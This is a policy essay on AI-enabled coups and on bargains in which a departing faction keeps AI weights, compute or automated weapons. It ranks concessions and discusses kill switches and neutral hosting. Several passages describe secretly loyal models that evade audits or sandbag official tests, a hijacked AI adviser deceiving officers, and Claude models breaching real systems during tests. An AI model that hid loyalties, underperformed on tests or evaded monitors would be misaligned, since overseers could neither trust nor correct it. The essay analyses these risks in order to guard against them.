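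Expectations can also defeat the stronger side. In August 1991 the Soviet officials who tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev had far more power than the resistance leader, Boris Yeltsin. But Yeltsin's camp spread the story that soldiers were abandoning the plotters in great numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey and called off the attack on parliament. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) retells this episode from Singh's book.

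In a podcast interview, Filan's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson explained how a small force could carry out a coup. If a tenth of the army occupies the key buildings and nobody objects in public, the other nine-tenths may accept the coup even if they all dislike it, because each unit thinks the others have joined.

One can write an officer's choice as a small calculation. He joins if

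*pO > (1 − p)F + M*

where *p* is the chance he gives the coup of succeeding, *O* what he loses by opposing a coup that succeeds, *F* what he loses by joining one that fails, and *M* the cost to him of doing something he thinks is wrong. Suppose *O* and *F* are both 10. An officer with no scruples (*M* = 0) joins once he thinks success is more likely than not. If *M* is 4, he needs to be 70 per cent sure. If *M* is 10 or more, no radio broadcast will persuade him.

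Scholars disagree about how large *M* usually is. Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. Orbach, a historian, objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana and that his data begin in 1950, so they leave out earlier coups in which belief mattered a great deal. In July 1944, both the German plotters and their opponents assumed that soldiers would not turn against Hitler while he lived, and the plot collapsed once officers learned he had survived. In Tokyo in 1936, army opinion turned against a revolt after the emperor ordered his generals to put it down.

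Orbach's cases do not refute Singh, since news of Hitler's survival also changed what officers expected each other to do. But they do suggest that convictions matter. Forethought argues that established democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

People can also refuse to cooperate after a coup. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that handed power back because much of society would not cooperate with it, and Sudan's generals found few people willing to work with them after their 2021 coup.

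### Loyalty to one leader

An AI system trained only to obey has no career to lose and no scruples, so *O*, *F* and *M* drop out of the calculation above, and the system carries out the order whatever outcome it predicts. Forethought calls an AI workforce singularly loyal if it serves one person or a small group ahead of the law and everyone else, even if it does so openly.

In one of Forethought's examples, a military buys robots to replace soldiers amid rising tension with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both him and the law without specifying which takes priority. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes follow him. Davidson thinks this would defeat the purpose of the American constitution, but he is not confident that its wording forbids it, because its drafters did not imagine a robot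 army. Armies may also hesitate to let a machine decide which orders are lawful.

If a faction also replaced civil servants with loyal AI systems, it would remove the officials who might leak, delay or resign. Strikes would matter less if machines could do the strikers' work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) contrasts loyal automated forces with today's human supporters, who can abandon a leader.

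A new government that inherited such systems would at least know what it had to change. If their loyalty came from standing instructions, the government could rewrite those in a day. If it came from training, the government would need engineers to retrain the systems, and the outgoing faction might employ the best ones. Forethought recommends that several officials approve large operations, that no single person command enough automated weapons for a coup, and that the weapons have an off-switch that doesn't rely on the AI's judgement.

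### Secret loyalty and what audits find

An AI system's loyalty can also be hidden. Forethought is most worried about the leaders of AI companies, who could order an obedient AI workforce to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would then build it into their successors. By the time an army bought AI for its weapons, the loyalty could be several generations old, and testing the AI at purchase would be too late.

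Davidson sees serious practical obstacles to hiding a loyalty in a model. Somebody might keep a copy of the model and examine it five years later with better tools. Employees might look at the training records. The loyal model would also probably not fly the drones itself. An army uses hundreds of different systems, and the model would have to shape all of them without the contractors' reviewers noticing.

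Research on detection is young, and its results are mixed. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditors on 56 models with hidden behaviours and found that their success varied greatly with how the models were trained. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that tests rarely exposed a secret loyalty even when the auditors knew whom it favoured, while checking the training data worked better. In both studies, researchers had planted the behaviour, so they could mark the auditors' answers. A new government would not know whether there was anything to find, and could conclude little from a clean result.

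The training data are therefore more useful to a successor than any amount of questioning the model. Forethought also proposes giving auditors the training code and its history, and having developers record a digital fingerprint of each model as soon as training ends, so that anyone can check later whether the files have changed. The fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty that the faction built in during training, because it is recorded afterward.

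### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

Forethought's third risk factor is that a few people could have much better AI than everyone else. This would be a risk even without AI in the army or the ministries. Forethought estimated that by 2030 a leading company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a model as capable as a human expert. Whoever controlled them could put more labour into planning, hacking and weapons research than the rest of the world combined.

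Access to advanced AI could narrow because fewer companies can pay for the largest training runs, and because companies keep dangerous abilities from the public while their own executives demand unrestricted use. An early example is Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company judged too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. Anthropic later gave access to selected companies, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. This was a sensible precaution, but it let one company choose who could prepare for attacks.

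Outsiders may not know what AI systems a company has. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that governments have little oversight of the systems companies use internally, which makes secrecy and speed possible. A secretly loyal model could also deliberately do badly on official tests. A new government would have the same trouble judging what a departed faction was running in a private data centre.

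### Project Prometheus, with the leader out of office

Forethought's report includes a fictional story that combines all three factors. In 2030 the American government gathers its most advanced AI work into one body, Project Prometheus, under Dr Nathan Reeves. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, so he has these systems make every future model secretly loyal to him. Outside testers don't detect the loyalty because their expertise is far behind the project's. The armed forces then adopt drones, tanks and communication networks with the same hidden loyalty. When the president moves to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

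The story depends heavily on an army that gets all its systems from one source and cannot check them. A faction that had governed through AI might already have created those conditions, because it would have chosen the police and military systems itself, with no independent auditor. Its successors would inherit those systems on their first day. A government short of money and staff would probably keep using them, so nobody would have to trick it into buying them.

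In other respects the faction would be worse off than Reeves. It could no longer order new systems for the state, and its force would shrink each time the government replaced a system it controlled. Its motive would also be obvious, so investigators would know to look for its involvement. Its remaining power would depend on which systems it still controlled.

| What the faction kept | What becomes easier | What still needs people | What the new government could see |
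|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and compute | Planning, propaganda and attacks on the state's computers | Soldiers and officials who accept the result | That a data centre is busy, but not with what |
| Weights, compute and robot factories | Designing and making weapons with a small workforce | Suppliers, builders and, for now, most repair work | Purchases, deliveries and new buildings |
| Automated weapons | Seizing a capital without persuading soldiers | Repairs and supplies, then running the country | The weapons it knows about |
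| A secret loyalty in the government's own systems | Turning or disabling part of the state's forces | Running the country afterwards | Possibly nothing until the order comes |

Weights and compute alone would not give the faction troops. Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI, and three of them (a flawed chain of command, secret loyalty and hacking) work only if the state has already automated its forces. The fourth is a secret build-up of new weapons, which needs factories. A new government could prevent most of these coups by keeping human soldiers and police for a few years. It would pay more for its security, though, and might fall behind foreign rivals.

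The faction could also manipulate officers' expectations without having any weapons. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser. The plotters hack it, and it tells all of them at once that the army supports the coup and that the matter is settled. The adviser plays the same role as the radio station in Singh's account, except that it can send each officer a private message. This would be much harder if officers took advice from at least two unrelated suppliers.

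### Automated force in December 2026

Hacking is the most advanced relevant ability. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could carry out multi-stage attacks, and the model can find and exploit unknown software weaknesses without help. Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests, after a mistake connected them to the internet. The models had been wrongly told that they were in a simulation.

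Criminals also use AI agents for hacking. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in such attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and said good security practice would stop nearly all of them. A faction could probably cause a great deal of disruption this way, especially in ministries with badly maintained computer systems. Taking command of an army's weapons would be much harder, and most armies still have few weapons that could act without their crews.

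Machines have begun to take ground in battle. *War by Other Means* (Severini, 2026) describes how, in December 2024, Ukraine's 13th Khartiia Brigade used armed ground vehicles and drones to overrun Russian positions near the town of Lyptsi, clear mines and set up a defensive perimeter with no Ukrainians on the field. Soldiers still piloted the machines from a distance. Radio jamming is so common that both armies now steer some drones through thin fibre-optic cables, which limit their range and movement. Both sides have also used fully autonomous drones, which have killed soldiers, but as of June 2026 these had only begun to affect strategy.

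AI has gone further in choosing targets. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, the American military used Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir that includes Anthropic's Claude. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and press reports citing American officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive says that a human makes the final decision. That person can refuse a target, but has little time to do so if the system proposes one every minute or two.

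A force without people would need abilities that machines still lack. To hold a street for a month, machines would have to recharge, reload and repair one another, which humans do at present. They would also have to keep operating when an opponent jams their signals. Much of what soldiers do in a coup is searching buildings and detaining people, and machines would have to do this as well, which is a different task from destroying a vehicle. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run and could eventually cost less than $1, but says that matching people at every task needs significant technical progress.

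Davidson also expected AI to learn political strategy later than coding or mathematics, because a computer can check a proof immediately while a political plan may take years to succeed or fail. But he was surprised by how persuasive AI already was in 2025.

### Objections to the scenario

Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI risk, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another, but warns that the gap may grow once AI does most AI research. If one company is three months ahead and research speeds up tenfold, its lead is equivalent to two and a half years of progress at the earlier pace, and the follower may have no defence against what the leader has built.

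This reply's implications for a departed faction depend on what the faction kept. If it kept a research laboratory and enough chips, it could pull ahead of the government's suppliers, but if it kept only a copy of last year's model, faster progress would make that copy obsolete sooner.

Others expect the government's defenders to gain the same abilities. Filan asked Davidson why everyone else would not use AI to stop the plotters. Davidson answered that equal AI does not give equal power over hardware. If the state owns the robots and has installed software loyal to the president, a critic with an equally good model can use it to write an excellent analysis but cannot load it onto the robots. This advantage helps a president more than a faction out of office, which would need a secret loyalty or a successful hack to use the other side's hardware.

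The need for human maintenance is a bigger obstacle to holding power than to seizing it. Severini expects people to move from fighting to repair, refinement and training, but not yet to disappear. Machines that break down after three days may still be enough for a coup that takes one night. After that, the plotters would need electricity, food deliveries, tax collectors and spare parts, and the people who provide these could refuse to help. Forethought replies that sufficiently advanced AI would replace them too. This is the most speculative part of the argument, because it requires automating most of an economy, not just an army.

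States also have far more force than companies. Forethought points out that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the plotters could stop other units from intervening. Davidson thinks that control of a tenth of an automated army might be enough if the other systems were designed to stay inactive in a constitutional crisis.

Battalions succeed in coups partly because other soldiers think they speak for the army. Drones from a private factory would look like an attack on the country, and soldiers who might have accepted a general would have good reason to shoot back. Filan mentioned Yevgeny Prigozhin, whose mercenaries marched towards Moscow in 2023 before he gave up. Davidson knew of no arms manufacturer that had staged a coup with its own weapons. He attributed this to the state's control over its soldiers and to the number of competing suppliers. Automation could weaken both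 protections. Until it does, a faction with loyalists inside the army is much more dangerous than one with a larger private arsenal.

A government could also nationalise a company that looked threatening. Severini doubts this would work, because the staff could leave, as OpenAI's threatened to do in 2023. Losing the staff would matter less to a state that only wanted to take the drones away than to one that wanted to keep innovating.

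Filan also argued that a leader who has built an AI with hidden loyalties knows that an AI can hide its goals, and should wonder whether his own AI is hiding others from him. Davidson thought a company could reassure itself with private tests the AI had never seen, but he agreed that the worry might stop a cautious leader from rushing AI into the army. A small faction in retirement would have fewer people and machines for such tests, and more to lose than a dictator with no other options.

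### Did mass armies protect democracy?

Ferejohn and Rosenbluth argue in *Forged Through Fire* (2017) that modern democracy grew out of wars that rulers could not fight without ordinary people. The Claremont Review of Books quotes their explanation that governments desperate for soldiers may have to pay more attention to the common man. In their account, democracy broke down when elites no longer needed citizens to defend them. A 2017 Marginal Revolution post about the book quotes their question of whether the alliance between mass politics and property will hold if the masses matter less to defence. If this history is right, automated armies would remove one of the reasons rulers have shared power.

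*The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) tested part of the idea with records of conscription, voting rights and coups since the early nineteenth century. It compared two explanations for why conscription might lead governments to extend the vote. If governments granted the vote in exchange for military service, the effect should be strongest during wars. If they feared armed men coming home, it should be strongest just after wars and should bring other democratic reforms too. The data fit the exchange explanation better. Conscription made governments more likely to extend the vote to more men, but only in wartime, and it had no detectable effect on democratisation beyond voting rights.

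They also did not find that conscript armies protected elected governments from coups. This counts against the view that citizen soldiers can be relied on to refuse, and it fits Singh's view that soldiers mostly follow whoever seems to be winning. Their sample includes only 47 extensions of the vote in 1,371 country-years, and it may be too small to detect a modest effect.

The timing also counts against the stronger version of the thesis. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014) uses data on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 to argue that railways made huge armies possible and that accurate long-range weapons later made them less desirable. Armies therefore came to depend less on numbers in the late twentieth century. Chile, South Africa and many other countries became democracies in the same period, so smaller armies evidently did not rule out democracy.

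Those smaller armies still consisted of people, however. Ingesson and colleagues compared conscripts with volunteers, who can both disobey, so their null result on coups provides very little evidence about weapons that cannot. A ruler's dependence on taxpayers and workers may matter more. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews the literature and concludes that the automation of labour threatens democracy most, and that automated armies and cheaper repression add to the danger. Forethought makes a related comparison with oil states, whose rulers can ignore citizens because they do not depend on their taxes. An outgoing faction that kept both its automated weapons and the profits of its AI company would not need soldiers or taxpayers.

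## Why retained AI could be more dangerous than retained command, and when it would not be

The danger of retained AI depends mainly on how strong the system is when the bargain begins and whether it gets stronger or weaker afterwards. An outgoing faction with automated weapons and a profitable AI company could do without the soldiers and taxpayers that earlier rulers needed, which could make it more dangerous than a faction that kept command of an army. A faction whose only asset is an ageing model on a few rented machines may not threaten anyone, whereas commanders of ordinary armies ended the transitions in Sudan and Myanmar.

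| Case | What the outgoing side or supplier kept | Who could check it | Did it pay for itself? | End date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | Command of the army, copper money, appointed senators, an amnesty | Ministers saw the ordinary budget but not the copper accounts | Partly | March 1998 for Pinochet's command, none for the copper money | Two shows of force, then slow erosion until 2019 |
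| Sudan | Two armed forces with their own companies and banks | Nobody, in practice | Yes | Disputed dates for handing over the chair and merging the forces | Coup in 2021, war from 2023 |
| South Africa | Cabinet seats, officials' jobs, amnesty for those who confessed | Parliament and the courts | No | 1999 for the cabinet seats | Handover without a coup |
| TikTok | 19.9 per cent of the shares and the algorithm | Oracle, itself a shareholder | Yes | None made public | ByteDance's influence is still in dispute |
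| OpenAI and Anthropic | Special shares that carry votes without profits | State attorneys general at OpenAI, the trust's directors at Anthropic | Yes | Only Anthropic's founders' share can lapse | Too early to tell |
| Claude | The training of each new version | Pentagon testers, before installation | Yes | Two-year agreement | The Pentagon tried to remove Anthropic, and the courts disagreed |
| Starlink | The running of the network | Nobody outside SpaceX | Yes | None made public | A reported blackout in 2022, and Ukraine still depends on it |

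The outcome was worst in Sudan, whose two forces were the least supervised and the best able to fund themselves. Chile's army still needed a yearly budget and had no rival force to fight. We cannot tell from the table which feature caused the harm in Sudan, because Sudan also had rival armies and foreign backers. The company cases are weak evidence about coups, since nobody in them had soldiers or wanted to govern, but they are more useful for understanding how a supplier keeps influence after a handover.

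South Africa's former rulers kept no force of their own, and their guarantees ended without a fight. But the ANC needed the officials whose jobs it protected. A faction whose staff the new government could easily replace might not get such good terms.

### How much force protects, and how much tempts

*Settling Old Scores* (1995), by the economist Daniel Sutter, models the commitment problem as a game. The old rulers may stay in power even when both sides would prefer a handover without trials, unless someone can enforce the pact afterward. An army that keeps its weapons can enforce the pact itself.

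The faction can also use the same weapons to overturn the pact. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how the two effects combine. Let *r* be the strength of the force the faction keeps, on a scale from 0 to 100.

If the government breaks the deal, it gains 20, perhaps from seized assets and the votes of people who want trials, but it loses *r* to the retained force. The government keeps the deal only if *r* is at least 20.

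If the faction attempts a coup, it succeeds with probability *p* = *r*/100. Ruling again is worth 100 to it, a failed coup costs it 50, and the deal is worth 40. It strikes if

*100p − 50(1 − p) > 40*

The left side equals 150*p* − 50, so the faction does better by breaking its word and striking once *p* is above 0.6, which means *r* above 60. When *r* is between 20 and 60, the force protects the faction without giving it a reason to strike. Below 20, the government can break its word with little to lose.

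Both limits change with the terms. If the deal were worth 70 to the faction, a coup would not be worthwhile until *r* passed 80. If a later government cut the deal's value to 10, a coup would be worthwhile from 40, so a force that had been harmless could become dangerous without growing. The lower limit would fall if voters lost interest in trials. If the government then stood to gain only 10 by breaking the deal, a force of 10 would be enough to deter it.

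The example has so far assumed a force that obeys every order from its owner. If people obey a coup order only half as effectively, so that *p* = *r*/200, even a full-strength force has only a 50 per cent chance of success. A coup is then worth 25 at full strength, and it is worth less than the deal at any strength.

Soldiers who would refuse to storm a parliament may still be willing to guard their commander, so their reluctance need not weaken his protection. In Chile, soldiers went to barracks when Pinochet called them, and nobody found out whether they would have gone further. How reluctant soldiers would be is a guess, and Sudan's soldiers did carry out a coup in 2021. But where this reluctance exists, an army can protect its former leaders at a strength that would be dangerous in AI systems that obey every order.

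### A force that grows or fades

The safe range helps only while the force stays inside it. The political scientist Robert Powell analysed the general problem in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). As Mohseni (2026) summarises the argument in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, a side that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to respect today's terms later, so the other side may prefer to act while it can. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that in Powell's account this can happen even when both sides have complete information. So more openness would not be enough to prevent it.

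Suppose the faction starts with a force of 30, well inside the range, and the force grows by 10 per cent a month. It reaches 58 in month 7 and 64 in month 8, when a coup becomes worthwhile. The government can work this out when it signs. If it breaks the deal at once, it will lose 30 and gain 20, a net loss of 10. If it waits until month 8, it faces a coup with a 64 per cent chance of success. If losing power would mean a loss of 100, its expected loss is 64. It therefore breaks a bargain it would have kept with an army whose strength stayed at 30.

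Suppose that the agreement freezes the system, and the force loses 5 per cent of its strength relative to its rivals each month. Its strength falls to 21 in month 7 and just below 20 in month 8, when it no longer protects anybody. This decline seems to favour the new government, but the faction can also calculate when it will happen.

A coup on the first day, at a strength of 30, is worth −5 to the faction, so it is a bad bet. But if the faction expects trials once its protection has gone, and fears them as much as a failed coup, waiting will lead to a loss of 50. Even if it first gained the full 40 that the deal was worth, it would end at −10, so it does better to attempt the coup at once.

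A faction whose force is fading therefore needs other protection before that force falls below the lower limit. In South Africa, amnesty and secure jobs provided such protection from the start. If similar guarantees cut the government's gain from breaking the deal to 10, the frozen system in the example would protect the faction until month 22, which might be long enough for courts to finish the immunity cases.

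Real governments would know far less than the ones in this example. Patell and Guest argue that America's foreign rivals need less reassurance if they doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that America would get one, or that it would use it. They also need it for less time if they expect to catch up. A new government unsure that its predecessors' system was growing might likewise wait and see. But doubt also weakens the protection the system provides, because a government will not fear a force it does not believe in.

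### How much AI changes

**Obedience.** This difference has the clearest effect in the example, because it makes a coup worthwhile at 60 when otherwise it never would be. A new government might try to restore the old reluctance by requiring the faction's AI to refuse illegal orders. Patell and Guest doubt that such a guarantee would hold. Reliable refusal is an unsolved technical problem, and the faction would have the model's weights, which anyone can use to cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse.

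In 1987 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in limits that let them fire only in response to an attack. In principle, they would protect without threatening. But a designer would have to define an attack, and for a faction that has given up power, the hard case is police arriving with an arrest warrant. A weapon that treats the arrest as an attack puts its owners above the law, while one that doesn't fails to protect them from the arrest they fear.

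AI systems' obedience matters less now than it will later, because holding buildings and detaining people still takes human beings. A faction that kept only today's models would need people for much of a coup, so its situation would be closer to the half-obedient case.

**Copying.** *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) notes that a developer can spread the huge cost of training one system over millions of copies. A general cannot copy a battalion in this way. But each running copy needs chips, so copying the files alone does not add strength. Copying matters more when the government wants the system back, since it cannot be sure of finding every copy. If the faction published the weights, even the faction could not recall them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) observes that developers lose control at that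 point. Everyone would then have the system, which would reduce the faction's advantage but leave the government with a different problem.

Armies can grow, as the RSF did by using gold revenue to recruit for years, but recruits are visible and take time to train. An AI system can become more capable through better software on the same machines, and it can help build its successor. Patell and Guest explain why a promise about the present system would not be enough. The system would also have to refuse to help build any successor that lacked the same limits, and every later system would have to do the same. Nobody knows how to make such a rule persist, and the attempt could lock in bad rules along with good ones. A ban on military work would not be enough either, since a model that does only civilian research may still discover something useful in a weapon.

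Growth seems the most dangerous of the seven differences. If a government accepts a force when it is safe and the force then grows, the government has to choose between attacking early and waiting to be attacked.

Armed forces have had their own income before, from copper in Chile and gold in Sudan. Income from AI may differ in how little of it would have to be spent on people. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025) describes an extreme scenario in which production and military power no longer depend on a country's population, and AI companies can refuse access to whole countries, with an effect something like that of a national strike. The paper presents this as a possibility to guard against, not a forecast.

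Mohseni's model of humans and AI systems also covers the people who control an obedient AI. In the model, the weaker side keeps its leverage only while the stronger side needs something from it or can suffer losses that are large relative to the stronger side's output. A government that supplies the faction's electricity and buys its services has leverage. But a fine that would have ruined a general might do little harm to a company that had grown a hundredfold, and a faction that ran its machines abroad and sold mainly there would need little from its own country.

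**AI systems do not retire.** When the last member who feared a trial has died, nobody needs the protection any more, but the heirs still have the force, and their aims may differ. Patell and Guest argue that good intentions today are a poor guide to later conduct, because the people in charge change and because the same people may want more once overwhelming power comes within reach. In Chile, a new commander weakened the army's attachment to Pinochet, but an AI system could pass to the heirs with its behaviour unchanged.

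Retained AI could be more dangerous than retained command because it could act faster. Pinochet's alert of 1990 took an evening, and a minister and a general settled it in private talks. A cyberattack could do its damage before any talks began. That speed would remove the pause in which both Chilean crises ended and make it more tempting to strike first. It would help much less with governing afterwards.

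**Concealment.** A force protects its owner only if the government knows about it, but a hidden force still threatens the government. Suppose the faction declares a force of 30 and hides another 35. The government believes the faction's strength is within the safe range, but the real total is 65, enough to make a coup worthwhile. Armies can hide rifles and bank accounts, but rarely large units. Patell and Guest think that ruling out undeclared AI systems might require a country to track large amounts of compute. Robots and drones would be easier to find, since somebody has to build, store and repair them.

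Several of these differences, taken separately, are matters of degree. Obedience and growth matter most because they push the faction above the upper limit. Copying and concealment keep the government from knowing that this has happened or correcting it.

### Why it might be less dangerous than an army

A frozen model loses value quickly when others keep improving. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* reports that Chinese developers released strong models that anyone could download in the same week of June 2026 that the US government restricted two leading Anthropic models. The article does not claim that the Chinese models were equal to the restricted ones. It also cites a British test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in three.

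But some of an old model's usefulness doesn't depend on being ahead. A ministry that never updates its computers remains just as vulnerable to old attacks. The 5 per cent decline in the example would suit a government that kept buying better systems and repairing its own, but would be too fast for one that didn't.

Large amounts of compute are also hard to hide. The largest training runs in 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Even a model whose weights are public needs specialised clusters to run at scale. A faction that left with a model's weights on a hard drive would therefore have something much less useful than an army until it had a data centre to run them.

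Inspectors would have more trouble with smaller sites. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, so the sites that could run one are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have trained it (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026, *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*).

Training may also become harder to detect. Kryś and colleagues describe methods that cut the traffic between machines by a factor of up to 500. Startups have already used them to train models of about ten billion parameters on chips on different continents, and in one run the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. These models did worse than others of their size, and the leading companies could adopt the same methods, so the methods do not seem likely to help others catch up. But a faction could still use them to split a forbidden training run among several cloud companies, so that no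 single company would see all of it.

These facts suggest that a government could police a freeze better than a complete surrender, because it has a fair chance of noticing that the faction is training a large model but a poor chance of finding every machine that runs an old one.

The new government is one of the faction's rivals, and it can buy AI from other suppliers. It loses that advantage if the tax office and the police still run on the faction's system. Replacing those systems early would do more for safety than adding promises.

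Retained command has also been dangerous to civilians, as in Myanmar and Sudan. A government that can leave its predecessors either a division of tanks under their own command or a frozen AI model with limited compute and no automated weapons should choose the model.

### The four prices, ranked

The table ranks the four concessions roughly from least to most threatening. Control of weights and compute takes up the last three rows because it covers very different things.

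| Price | Protection for the faction | Threat to the government | How the threat changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Weak alone, since a later government could repeal it | Almost none | Stays that way |
| Shares with ordinary votes or none | Weak alone, but they raise the value of the deal | Low, though money can buy influence and chips | Grows with the company |
| Seats on oversight bodies | Weak, mostly early warning | Low, but higher with a veto over replacement systems | Fades if the government finds other suppliers |
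| Weights alone | Weak, because the faction can do little with them at first | Low at first | Jumps if the faction obtains compute |
| Weights with compute | Moderate | Moderate | Fades if the system is frozen |
| Weights, compute and a training team | Strong | High | Grows |

Letting the faction keep only the weights is a bad deal for both sides, even though it looks like a modest concession. The faction gets little protection, because the government knows the faction cannot run much. The government can never confirm that it has removed the danger, which may return years later when compute is cheaper. If the faction insists on keeping something, a declared system on known machines would usually be better, since the government could at least measure it.

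A training team lets a faction strengthen its retained AI, which would otherwise fall behind. A government that concedes weights and compute should therefore refuse to let the faction keep its training team, or hire the team itself. This is hard to enforce, because engineers can leave the faction's payroll and keep talking to it, and AI systems increasingly do the training work themselves.

The weaker prices are worth more together than the table suggests. Immunity lowers the government's potential gain from breaking its word, since it would have to attack a law as well as a person. Shares that lose value in a crisis increase the faction's losses if it attacked. In the example, shares that raised the value of the deal from 40 to 55 would move the upper limit from 60 to 70, and immunity that cut the government's gain from 20 to 10 would halve the force needed for protection. The range would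 then run from 10 to 70, and a mistake about the faction's strength would be less likely to end the peace.

This ranking assumes that the courts work. Where they don't, immunity and shares protect hardly anyone, and a faction will insist on the options in the bottom rows.

### End dates and split custody

An end date for the force is sensible only if the faction will still be safe the day after it. Otherwise the date has the same effect as the merger deadline in Sudan. One way to avoid this is to tie the end to an event, such as the final ruling on the last immunity application, with an outer limit so that nobody can prolong the cases for decades. Another is to reduce the system in small steps. Powell's argument applies to shifts of power that are large and fast compared with the losses from fighting. A faction that loses a tenth of its compute each quarter may never find fighting worthwhile,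 provided its other guarantees improve at the same time.

Money paid up front would prove little about the faction's intentions. Patell and Guest argue that an aggressive side gains more from a quiet period than a peaceful side does, because it can use the time to prepare, so it will pay the same amount to look peaceful. They have more hope for a deposit that a side loses if it attacks.

In their version, the owner keeps a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little influence, and uses them over a network. The host can seize or destroy the chips if the owner breaks its word. They prefer this to a deposit returned on a fixed date, since the owner could wait for that date and then attack. In an exit bargain, a neutral country could host the faction's compute, up to a fixed limit. The new government could not raid the building, and the faction would lose its machines if it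 attacked.

Patell and Guest note that a deposit that seems enormous now may be trivial to someone whose AI has made them far richer, and that a strong enough owner could take the chips back by force. The owner would have to attack the host and the victim at the same moment, though, which is harder than attacking one of them. In an exit bargain, the new government might also press the host to switch the machines off, and if the host gave in, the faction would lose its protection without any fighting. The faction would want a host that doesn't need the new government's trade, and probably more than one.

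The job can also be split among several parties in the same country. According to *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an AI system can be interrupted at many levels, from a single chip to a whole data centre or its network connection, and whoever has technical control at a given level need not be the system's owner or developer. A neutral company could run the building while a court-appointed engineer held the passwords needed to change the model. Neither the faction nor the ministry could then alter the system alone.

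There are also proposals for hardware that enforces agreements by itself. Hall reports in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests a chip that stops unless a message from the authorities arrives every minute. In an exit bargain, the message would have to come from the neutral party, because a faction that needed the government's permission every minute would have no protection.

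### The state's power to switch AI off

A government that could reliably shut down a departed faction's system would have much less to fear from it. This is not hard at a single known site, where "you literally unplug a cable", as Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall. He thinks shutting a system down everywhere would be close to impossible, and the people in charge of a switch often have reason not to use it, because stopping a system is expensive.

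Colgan and colleagues find that American authorities could not lawfully cut the power to a runaway AI fast enough. They describe six steps, from monitoring and withdrawing passwords up to disconnecting a building from the grid. Even the last step may not work, because backup generators kept data centres running in two recent cases when the grid connection failed. They consider only an AI that has escaped its owners, and set human misuse aside because a misused system has an owner whom the authorities can order to act. A hostile faction would ignore the order. It might also be both the developer and the data-centre operator, on whom the first four steps largely depend. In that case the government would have to act through the network companies and the electricity supply, or by a police raid.

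The main American proposal has a similar gap. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House in July and which was still in committee in September, would require large AI companies to be able to stop their systems. After a "covered incident", the homeland security secretary could order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. But these incidents are mostly ones in which an AI does something its developer or operator did not intend, so the act might not cover a loyal system that carried out its owner's coup plan.

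The bill would also miss many private systems. It covers companies that offer a model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so a faction that ran its model only for itself would fall outside. If a covered company's AI hid an ability or intention from a monitoring system, that would count as an incident, which might catch a secret loyalty.

Congress could close these gaps by adding misuse and private systems to the bill, but that would also widen a power that a government could abuse, as Washington showed the same summer.

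On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. Officials said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the test had exposed a few minor weaknesses that other public models also had.

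In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the legal authority was plausible but the order was not based on a set standard. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities, and the defence secretary, already in a dispute with Anthropic, celebrated. About two weeks later, Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls (Fortune, 2026). Transformer called the power to switch off a working system "a new instrument of state power".

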